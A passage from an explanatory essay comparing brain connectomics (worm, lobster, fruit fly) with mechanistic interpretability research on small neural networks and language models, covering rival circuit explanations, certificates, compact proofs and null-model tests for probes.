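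The measured signals also predicted which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed worm better than synapse counts or the simulation did. However, the engineered strain crawled at 0.03 millimetres per second or less, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Randi and colleagues also activated neurons one at a time, which can't show what happens when two signals arrive together. Drifting neuropeptides may also matter more in a tiny worm than in a large brain.

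Like the list of causal transistor pairs that Wang and Kording's network produced for the chip, this atlas records what affects what, but not what the effects are for. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, researchers simulated a core set of neurons for crawling forwards and backwards, activated them one at a time, and compared the results with the atlas. Without stimulation, the simulated network settled into a state in which its forward neurons were more active than its reversal neurons.

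### The lobster's stomach

A small circuit in lobsters and crabs suggests that even if we measured every synapse, the measurements would still be hard to interpret. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, a pattern of commands to stomach muscles that repeats about every second and a half in a lobster. A pacemaker group of neurons fires a burst and inhibits two types of follower neuron, called LP and PY. When the inhibition wears off, LP fires first, then PY.

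Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with one model neuron for the pacemaker group and one for each follower type. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all chosen to behave like real neurons in isolation. Seven synapses joined them. Four synapses could take any of five strengths and the three leading to PY any of six, ranging from no effect to enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed. Trying every combination gives:

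5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20% of the circuits, 4,047,375, fired in the right order. To find those that resembled a real lobster's, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features, such as burst length and the gaps between bursts, in recordings from 99 animals. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features fell within the range found in the animals.

The successful circuits had little else in common. All 150 combinations of model neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from the lowest to the highest. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. Synapse strengths varied widely even among 633 circuits whose rhythms matched a chosen example to within 10% on every feature. Conversely, circuits with identical synapses but different neurons could produce quite different rhythms, or none.

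An anatomist who knew the strength of every synapse in one lobster would therefore have trouble saying which strengths mattered. Averaging over many lobsters might make this harder, because a strong synapse may compensate for a weak one elsewhere in the same animal, and the averaged circuit might not work. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a 2025 follow-up, shows that the rhythm also tolerates changes in synapses better than changes in the neurons' own electrical properties, which a wiring diagram doesn't record.

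But circuits with different numbers can have the same explanation. In the successful circuits, the pacemaker still inhibits the followers, which then fire in the right order. Putnam's peg is similar, in that its shape rather than its material explains the result. Prinz and colleagues could see which features were shared because they had millions of circuits to compare and had decided beforehand what counted as a good rhythm. A complete record of one animal provides neither the other circuits nor the definition of a good rhythm.

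These circuits were simplified simulations. A real lobster's circuit also has to keep working when chemicals alter its neurons and synapses, which could rule out many of the 452,516 circuits. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether searching a database of models could adequately show how variable real circuits are. The basic result has nevertheless held up in more detailed models. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) used a version of the crab's circuit with 31 adjustable parameters, and very different settings again produced similar activity.

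### The fly's eye

The most encouraging case comes from the fruit fly, because researchers had a good idea of what the circuit was for. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model of the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. It contained 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, all taken from anatomical data. For each connection they assumed:

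strength = sign × number of synapses × strength of one synapse

The connectome gave the number of synapses in each connection, and gene expression data showed whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The strength of a single synapse was unknown, but it was assumed to be the same for every connection between the same two types of neuron. Each type also had an unknown resting voltage and response speed. This left 734 numbers to find, compared with well over a million if the wiring had been unknown.

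Lappalainen and colleagues found these numbers by training the model to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies. A second network converted the model's activity into an estimate of motion, but it received the activity from only one instant at a time. Detecting motion requires comparing two moments, so the fly model had to make that comparison. The researchers trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier experiments.

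Fly neurons in this system tend to respond either to light increasing or to light decreasing. The preference was known for 32 types, and the middle prediction of the ten models was right for all of them. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5, the fly's well-known motion detectors, as selective for direction. When the researchers removed some of the information, the predictions failed in a revealing order:

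| What the model was given | Light or dark preference | Whether T4 and T5 are selective for direction | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and the motion task | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random settings, no task | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Motion task, signs, and which neurons connect, but no synapse counts | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |

Wiring and signs were thus enough for the simpler property. Predicting what the motion detectors do also took the task.

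Even then the answer was not unique. One kind of T4 neuron, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. In the 50 models, T4c preferred upward motion in one group, downward motion in another, and no direction in a third. The upward group performed best, with an average error of 5.297, but the downward group's error was less than half a percent higher, at 5.316. The two groups relied on opposite mechanisms, in which two of T4c's input neurons, Mi4 and Mi9, swapped their preferences for light and dark. One recording from T4c is enough to determine which mechanism is right, and therefore which input neuron prefers light and which prefers dark.

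The best models also provided an explanation of how T4c works. Bright edges excite it quickly through inputs at the centre of its field of view and inhibit it more slowly through inputs to one side. When an edge moves in the preferred direction, the excitation arrives before the inhibition. When it moves the other way, the inhibition starts earlier, so the two overlap and largely cancel. Experiments had already found this arrangement, and the match is good evidence that the method can recover a real mechanism.

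Fly neurons connect to only a few others, which helped. Lappalainen and colleagues tested the effect of sparse connections on artificial networks that read handwritten digits, predicting each network's activity from only its connections and its task. The correlation between real and predicted activity was 0.85 when networks had 10% of the possible connections, but fell to 0.38 when they had 80%. With rough estimates of connection strength as well, it stayed above 0.9 throughout.

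Choosing the right task was easier here than elsewhere because neuroscientists had studied motion detection in flies for years. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* similarly observes that most published models in the field have predicted simple functions that recordings had already explained. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) makes riskier predictions. It uses the wiring to predict that six less familiar types of fly neuron detect the orientation of edges and so contribute to seeing shapes. This didn't require training a model, but it did require knowing what an orientation detector might look like. The predictions are specific enough for experiments to refute.

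### How many neurons to record

When nobody knows what task a circuit performs, a model of it can be fitted to recordings of neural activity instead. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) examined how many neurons must be recorded. The researchers used a "teacher" network to stand in for a brain, and gave a "student" network the same wiring but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, and checked whether it also matched the others. Two of the teachers had wiring from real flies, one from a larva's movement circuits and one from the adult's internal compass.

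Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the activity of the rest well above chance, but the same procedure failed without the connectome. The minimum number of recorded neurons depends on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, and not on the total number of neurons. If a thousand neurons all follow mixtures of three patterns, a few well-chosen neurons reveal how the patterns are changing, and the wiring helps determine what the other neurons do.

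Knowing a network's wiring and its task can still leave its activity uncertain, as it did for the T4c neurons. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar report that a connectome is often insufficient to determine a network's activity, even when the network performs a specific task. Their method can identify which neurons are most worth recording next. But they tested it on two artificial networks, a "teacher" and a "student" trained to match it, which differed only in settings the student could adjust. A real fly also has neuropeptides and other influences that the student might not be able to reproduce with any settings.

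### Whole flies, simulated and announced

By 2024, researchers had mapped the connectome of a fly's entire brain. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes the simplest simulation of it, by Philip Shiu and colleagues. They gave every neuron the same properties and set each connection's strength to its signed synapse count times a single constant, which they chose by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons involved in feeding. This is impressive for such a crude model, especially since nobody trained it to do so. However, the result covers one short route from taste to movement, in a brain without a body.

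In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of a virtual fly controlled by the upload. Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* described several behaviours driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics. It also cited 95% accuracy in predicting motor behaviour, but that figure came from an earlier model without a body.

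The video showed less than this. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon had joined a brain connectome, part of a visual system and a model of a fly's body, then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the fly walk. Eon had not published the details. Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the motion-detection model, objected that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, telling The Transmitter that the simulated fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

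Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues supported the objection with an experiment. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. After training, the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its connectome can hardly contain instructions for walking, and the training must have supplied most of the skill. The worm's connectome serves as a null model, like the untrained networks that Sutter and colleagues used.

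Researchers have continued to improve the maps. In June 2026 *Nature* published one that shows how a fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the nervous system consists largely of local circuits that coordinate behaviour together. This is evidence against the idea that one centre controls everything. Maps support conclusions like this well because they concern how the system is organised.

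Later that year, a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons, led to many demonstrations. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that programmers soon had it running Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most did not show a complete path from sensation to movement. The fly in Mineault's title appeared to play Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, but its creator had trained it heavily on one song. It failed on others and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers had added a flexible trained controller or changed the connectome's connection strengths by training, which made the fly's wiring irrelevant. Getting an intact connectome to turn sensory input into movement on its own remained a research problem.

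### What a language model's file already contains

Researchers could predict much more from the wiring when they added a plausible task, as with the fly's eye, or measurements of activity, as in the networks of Beiran and Litwin-Kumar. The task has to be one that the circuit actually performs. The walking fly with a worm's nervous system showed that training on an arbitrary task is not enough.

Much of this help replaced missing information that, as Olah pointed out, anyone with a language model's files already has. The model also has no unseen chemicals carrying signals between its units, so the failures of prediction in the worm don't apply to it.

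A later stage of the fly study more closely resembles research on language models. Once Lappalainen and colleagues had trained their 50 models, they knew every number in them, but they still had to separate the currents entering T4c, test it with flashes and moving edges, and compare the models that disagreed. They knew from earlier experiments that T4c detects motion, which inputs to examine, and what a correct answer would look like. Researchers studying a language model have the numbers from the start, but they seldom have a comparable list of parts and functions.

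## Small networks that can be searched completely

People usually blame size when they fail to understand a brain or a language model. Nobody can test every possible explanation of a system with millions of parts, so a failure might only mean that the search was too short. In a network with a handful of units, researchers can test every combination of parts on a task they understand completely. If several explanations still pass every test, researchers can't choose between them by searching longer.

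### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies that interpretability researchers mostly follow. In "where then what", they find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, then work out what its units compute. In "what then where", they write down an algorithm, then look for units whose activations behave like the algorithm's variables. They check the match by copying activations from one run into another, as Sutter and colleagues did with the sentence about the mango.

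Méloux and colleagues tested whether either strategy leads to a single answer. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. For the first strategy, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network and kept the 85 that always answered correctly. They then looked for every consistent way to label each circuit's units as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 per circuit. For the second strategy, they tried only two algorithms and found that both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

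One circuit, from another network of the same shape, shows where so many labellings come from. It has two units in the first hidden layer, here called P and Q, and two in the second, R and S. P is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are. To read P as a gate, a researcher has to choose a cutoff and count any activation above it as 1. With a low cutoff P is a NAND gate, and with a high one it is a NOR gate. The other hidden units offer similar choices. Méloux and colleagues list 24 consistent labellings of this circuit, including these two:

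| | Both inputs 0 | One input 1 | Both inputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (NAND) in both labellings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q (NOR) in both labellings | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R in the first labelling | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S in the first labelling | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R in the second labelling | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S in the second labelling | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first labelling, the output unit reverses R and ignores S. In the second, S computes the answer, and the output unit copies S and ignores R. Both labellings are right for every input, but the unit that carries the answer differs between them.

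The figure of 24 somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because some labellings differ only in how a gate would respond to a combination that the earlier units never produce. If we count only the values that the units take on the four possible inputs, six different labellings remain. Chalmers's reply to Putnam suggests that an experimenter could reduce the number further by forcing R to change while holding S fixed and checking whether the output changes too.

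The second strategy does use interventions, and it left fewer rival explanations for this network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted, all versions of "at least one input, but not both". Two of them differ only in having their internal 0s and 1s reversed, and the other two repeat an unnecessary step. Even the simplest formula fitted in two places, because either of two units could represent "at least one input". Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different units as a rival explanation, since it implies a different chain of causes.

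The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it had fewer units to spare for each gate, but adding gates beyond about four brought no further improvement. Méloux and colleagues also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone, with three units each before the output, contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

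### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

Two networks can also do the same task equally well in different ways. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries its state forward. Each network had six hidden units, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy.

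He and colleagues let a network read three digits, replaced the activations of some units with those from a run on three other digits, and let it continue. If those units carry the running answer, the final answer should reflect the other three digits. They calculated the exact success rate for every set of units and defined a network's circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had circuits of two units, nineteen had circuits of three, and one had a circuit of four.

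These sizes depend partly on the 90% threshold. A network whose best pair succeeds 91% of the time has a circuit of two, and one whose best pair succeeds 89% of the time has a circuit of at least three, though the networks may be nearly the same inside.

The comparison of language models is more convincing. He and colleagues used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and five models of the same architecture that other researchers had trained with a single recipe but different random starting weights. The task was again to name the person who receives something. For each model, they picked the 14 most influential of its 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another, and tested all 16,384 subsets of those 14 on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

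All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads to pass the 90% threshold, and the others needed two. The best pair in GPT-2 small succeeded only 47% of the time, compared with 90.5% to 97.5% in the other models, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the difference. The five models with a common recipe used different pairs, but always one head from layer 8 and one from layer 9 or 10.

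This experiment also provides evidence that rival explanations don't always exist. Among the subsets tested in each model, only one set of the smallest size passed. In each of the five sibling models, that set was the only one of all 10,296 possible pairs of heads to pass. However, this result shows only where the circuit is. Méloux and colleagues found that a single circuit can be labelled in many ways, and He and colleagues did not try to label what the heads compute.

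### What experiments can establish, and at what cost

Nobody can try every prompt on a language model, so a claim about its circuit always rests on a sample. He and colleagues worked out which claims a finite number of experiments can establish. They call a rule for asserting a claim a certificate if it is wrong at most a fraction α of the time, whatever the network turns out to be like. The minimum average number of experiments is:

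n = ln(1/α) / D

D measures how much we learn, on average, from one experiment about whether we are studying the actual network or the most similar network for which the claim is false. If the two networks would give identical results in every available experiment, D is zero and no amount of data can establish the claim.

For a set of heads that succeeds in a fraction μ of swaps, where the claim is that μ exceeds a threshold τ, the formula is:

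D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

In these examples, τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05. In one of the five sibling models, the best pair succeeded 97.5% of the time, so D is about 0.043 and the minimum is about 70 experiments. The certificate that He and colleagues designed typically took 391. In GPT-2 small, the best three heads succeeded 90.5% of the time, just above the threshold, so the minimum rises to roughly 20,000 experiments. The certificate took about 94,000. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of experiments a claim needs.

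Researchers usually just measure success on a batch of prompts and report whether it exceeds the threshold. When He and colleagues tested this practice on claims that were false by half a percentage point, it gave a wrong report 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Part of the reason is that when many sets of heads are compared, one is likely to do well by luck.

He and colleagues also used the formula to show how much internal access can help. They built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs at a chosen delay follow the same statistics for every input. An observer who sees only those inputs and outputs cannot tell the networks apart, however many trials are run. An observer who also records a single internal unit can reach odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is in about 17 trials.

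He and colleagues then tried the method on seven larger language models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered 223 claims, along with how much computation they expected each to take, and certified 220 of them. One example can show that a small set of attention heads is enough, but showing that no smaller set would do means ruling out every one, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions when they had to check all pairs. Three models from the same family recalled capital cities almost perfectly, yet one needed exactly two heads and the other two needed exactly three.

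A certificate is reliable evidence for a narrow claim, such as that swapping three particular heads changes the model's answer. It does not show what information those heads hold or how earlier layers produced it.

### Two algorithms for combining shuffles

In 2023, two interpretability teams had already reverse-engineered the same kind of small network trained on the same task and reached different conclusions about its algorithm.

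The task is to combine two permutations, or shuffles, of five objects. Performing one shuffle after another is equivalent to a single shuffle. There are 120 shuffles, so the full table of pairs has 14,400 entries. In the version *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes, the network trains on 40% of the table and has to fill in the rest. Every shuffle in the test also appears in training and only the combinations are new, so the network can succeed only by learning the rule. These networks have one hidden layer. They typically memorise the training examples first and start answering new ones correctly much later, a delay called grokking.

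Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. Mathematicians have long known how to choose the matrices so that multiplying them corresponds to combining the shuffles. To score a possible answer *c* for the product of *a* and *b*, the network would compute:

score(c) = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

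Here ρ(a) is the matrix for *a*, *c*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c*, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If *c* is the right answer, undoing it cancels the product, which leaves the shuffle that moves nothing, and that shuffle's matrix has the largest trace.

Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence for their algorithm. With just two kinds of matrix, it accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. They could recover the matrices from the hidden units. When they replaced the units' activity with the exact matrix entries, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell by 70%. The network did worse than guessing when they removed the part of the activity that matched the main product matrix.

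In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a simple circuit that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. They concluded that the units check where individual objects go. For example, a unit might check whether the combined shuffle moves object 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves object 1 to some middle place, and the second moves whatever is in one particular place to place 5. Object 1 ends up in place 5 only if those two places are the same.

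The unit makes this comparison by adding two numbers. For middle places 1 to 5, the first shuffle might contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the second −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. If both places are 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If the first shuffle moves object 1 to place 2 but the second fills place 5 from place 4, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The unit then becomes active, which counts against any answer that puts object 1 in place 5. The unit outputs zero when the sum is negative, so another unit with the signs reversed detects those mismatches. Five objects and five places give 25 such checks, which are enough to identify any shuffle.

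The sets of shuffles that these units respond to are called cosets. Stander and colleagues tested their account on 128 networks. As they expected, reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, and reversing the signs of both left it at 100%. They also let the units respond equally to positive and negative sums, so that no unit would miss a mismatch. This lowered the networks' loss, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

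Much of the evidence fitted both accounts because they rank the possible answers in the same order. In the main kind of matrix that these networks learned, the trace equals the number of objects a shuffle leaves in place, minus 1. The matrix score for *c* is therefore the number of objects that *c* and the true answer send to the same place, minus 1. Counting the successful checks in the coset account gives the same ranking, so a researcher who looked only at the network's scores couldn't tell the two algorithms apart.

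### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested such explanations by using them to prove how accurate a network is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Anyone can prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every input, even without understanding how it works. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less computation, because the explanation makes many of the checks unnecessary.

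Gross and colleagues used networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by giving far more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Averaged over 151 networks, three of the proofs compare as follows:

| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the network's inside | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
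| Cubic | The network's separate parts, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 95.31% | About 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | More of the explanation | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The guarantee weakens further in the shorter proofs because trained weights also contain small irregularities that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume they always combine in the worst way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice.

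For the shuffle networks, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that use an explanation to build an idealised copy of the network. Each program calculates the right answer's lead in the copy and how much the real network's scores could differ from the copy's. If the right answer leads by 10 points and the differences could reduce this lead by at most 6, the real network must also get that input right. Any guarantee the program gives is true even if the explanation is wrong, because the program checks the explanation against the real weights.

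The coset account could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network. It specifies which sums must be zero but not how large the others should be, so a network with the wrong sizes could satisfy it and still perform badly. The matrix account left out how the units carry out the multiplication. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices permute a small set of directions, five evenly spaced ones in the main case, and each hidden unit compares one pair of them. This explains why the units can look like either matrix entries or cosets.

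With the new explanation, Wu and colleagues could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, about three times faster than by brute force. They could guarantee nothing for most of the rest. When they inspected those networks, they found that many departed from the explanation. Some, for instance, lacked certain pairs of directions. They learned from the failed proofs that they understood only about half of the networks, though all 100 had earlier appeared to fit both previous accounts.

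They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not work the way the coset account describes, and the results came out in the same direction. Passing those tests was therefore only weak evidence for the account.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to assess the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation, whatever method produced it. But a weak guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation, since the proof may be clumsy. The networks in these studies are tiny. Brute force is impossible for a language model, and assuming the worst case about small irregularities weakens the guarantee more as parts are added.

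### Networks with a planted answer

Researchers can also test a method on a network built to contain a known answer. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly which parts carry out which steps, as they do with the 6502. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that compiled networks look nothing like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no unit has more than one job, so a method could do well on them because they are so tidy.

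Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ordinary-looking networks to follow a known program. They assigned each step of the program to a part of the network and ran both on two inputs. In both the program and the network, they then copied the result of the same step from one run into the other. Training adjusted the weights until the network's answer after this change matched the program's.

This procedure alone never tests the parts that have no assigned step. If the program computes 3*x* + 2 and one unit is assigned the whole computation, other units may still contribute to the answer even when that unit passes every swap. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped the unassigned parts during training and penalised any change in the answer. Some parts outside the planned circuit had large effects without this penalty, but very little effect with it.

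Their collection has grown to 86 networks. They used 16 of them to compare five automated methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which deletes connections whose removal makes little difference, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons without known answers had shown a less clear difference between the two. A faster method, which estimates the effect of each connection instead of measuring it, did poorly, but a refined version came close to ACDC.

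Training guarantees that the planted program passes the tests, but other programs might pass them too. The networks also have clean boundaries because Gupta and colleagues imposed them. A method that fails on these networks will probably fail on harder ones, but success is less informative because a network trained without this constraint may have no such boundaries.

### Networks of 10, 32 and 432 numbers

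The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI safety, looked for the smallest networks it could not explain. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). The family ARC studied longest takes a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

The simplest network ARC describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to pick the smaller. Its decision depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers, and the weights vary across six regions of possible inputs. In four regions the weights are unequal, but in a way that can't cause a wrong answer. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about 1 part in 2,000, so the network fails only when the numbers are almost equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is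 very close to the measured rate.

ARC defines full understanding by how much remains surprising. Each yes-or-no check with an unpredictable result adds one bit of surprise. The checks on the 10-parameter network add up to 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for the unequal weights and 22 for the nearly equal ones. Training must also have used about 40 bits to select such a precise network from all possible ones, so nothing about the network's success is left to explain.

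ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, which handles three numbers and is correct 98.5% of the time. The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is correct 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do. Most of these track the largest number so far with one position left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest number reveals the second largest. Most of the other 11 units have too many strong connections to separate this way.

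ARC used the idea to handwrite the weights of a better network, which has 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy. This shows that ARC understands one good way to do the task, but it could not match most of the trained network's units to those in the handwritten network.

ARC's definition is demanding, and few people would require an engineer to account for every bit of a chip's success. ARC says its approach is perhaps not best described as interpretability, since it wants algorithms that produce accurate estimates whether or not a person can follow them. But the researchers' understanding was incomplete by any standard, since they could not explain most of the hidden units despite having complete access to all 432 numbers. Engineers do understand the 6502, which has about eight times that many transistors.

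### Whether rival explanations do any harm

One reply to these results is that a single explanation is unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists accept both. If several explanations of a network all let people predict and control it, people can use whichever is most convenient.

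That is reasonable when the explanations agree on everything someone wants to know. All 24 labellings of the XOR circuit predict its output equally well, but they differ on whether the output depends on R or on S, which a person would need to know to disable the circuit by removing one unit. Unlike the two formulations of mechanics, which always predict the same experimental results, rival explanations of a network often predict different ones, and people may not have run the experiment that would distinguish them.

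A second reply is that stricter criteria would remove the rival explanations, and some criteria do. Swapping the unassigned parts revealed circuits that performed only part of the computation, and the proofs showed that an account that had passed its interventions was incomplete. Requiring the smallest circuit singled out one set of heads in each of the six GPT-2 models. In the XOR networks, however, Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that anyone should reject a quite different explanation because it uses one more unit. They would prefer a test that has to account for everything left out of the circuit, or several independent tests at once. They also acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unattainable.

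Further research on the shuffle networks resolved the conflict between the matrix account and the coset account. Both turned out to describe something real, and each left out part of what the other described. Either could be used to predict the networks' answers, but neither explained why the networks learn one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the common kind shuffles a set of five directions, so a complete circuit needs 25 units. The rarer kind needs at least ten directions and therefore 100 units.

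## What interpretability recovers from large language models

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the first account of the shuffle networks, now leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said of the latest account, "I think I believe the third paper", but added that he wasn't entirely sure. Language models are much larger than those networks, and nobody knows beforehand which algorithms they have learned.

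The main methods for studying language models resemble those that revealed little about the microprocessor. A probe is similar to a tuning curve, ablation is a kind of lesion, and a sparse autoencoder does much the same job as matrix factorisation. Each improves on its counterpart in some way but can still produce convincing results that are wrong.

### Probes and tuning curves

A tuning curve describes a single unit, whereas a probe combines many activations and can detect information spread across a whole layer. Researchers also test probes on examples held back from training. In work that Nanda discussed with Wiblin, probes detected harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when the wording had got past the model's usual refusals. The probes need so little computation that they can run on every request.

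A reliable correlation is enough to build a detector, but not to explain how a system works. The activity of some of the chip's transistors tracked brightness, though they played no part in producing it, and neural networks also contain information they don't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which networks encoded grammatical properties that their task didn't require. In other experiments, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the network relied on the information. Similarly, researchers can read the category of a picture from activity across much of a person's visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it.

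A probe can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

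The 2025 paper does the same to BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. It gives the randomized model 300 sentences from film reviews and looks for activity that correlates with whether the review is positive. Some correlations pass the usual significance threshold, and a simple probe predicts the sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but a probe can also succeed for another reason. Words such as "dreadful" already reveal a film review's sentiment. Random layers scramble each word in a consistent way, so a probe can probably still detect which words were there. A researcher who reported that this network "represents sentiment" would be mistaking a property of film reviews for a property of BERT.

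### How to compare a finding with a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same method on null models. For a probe, the test goes as follows:

1. Train the probe on the real network and record its accuracy on new examples.
2. Make *B* copies of the network with the same architecture but random weights.
3. Train a new probe on each copy in exactly the same way, and record its accuracy.
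4. Count the copies that score at least as well as the real network, and calculate:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 copies matches the real network, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine do, it is 10/101, or about 0.1, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. The 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the real network as a member of the group, which keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen limit, however few copies there are. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

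The researchers tried this on three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each time:

| What the probe predicted | Trained model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive | BERT | Every layer did better | No layer was distinguishable |
| The part of speech of each word | BERT | Every layer did better | Only the middle layers did better |
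| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | Every layer did better | The final layers did better |

For the place names, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each word before its first layer. The embeddings alone predicted location with an R² of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 after the random layers, and the trained layers did somewhat better. Because the embeddings were kept, the test measured what the layers added to them.

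A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, because much of what a probe needs to identify a noun is in the word itself and survives a pass through random layers. Failure means only that the probe gives no good evidence that training put the information there. The paper calls the test a low bar. Passing it can show that training produced something, but doesn't prove any one explanation of what it produced, since several incompatible explanations may all pass.

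### Ablation and lesions

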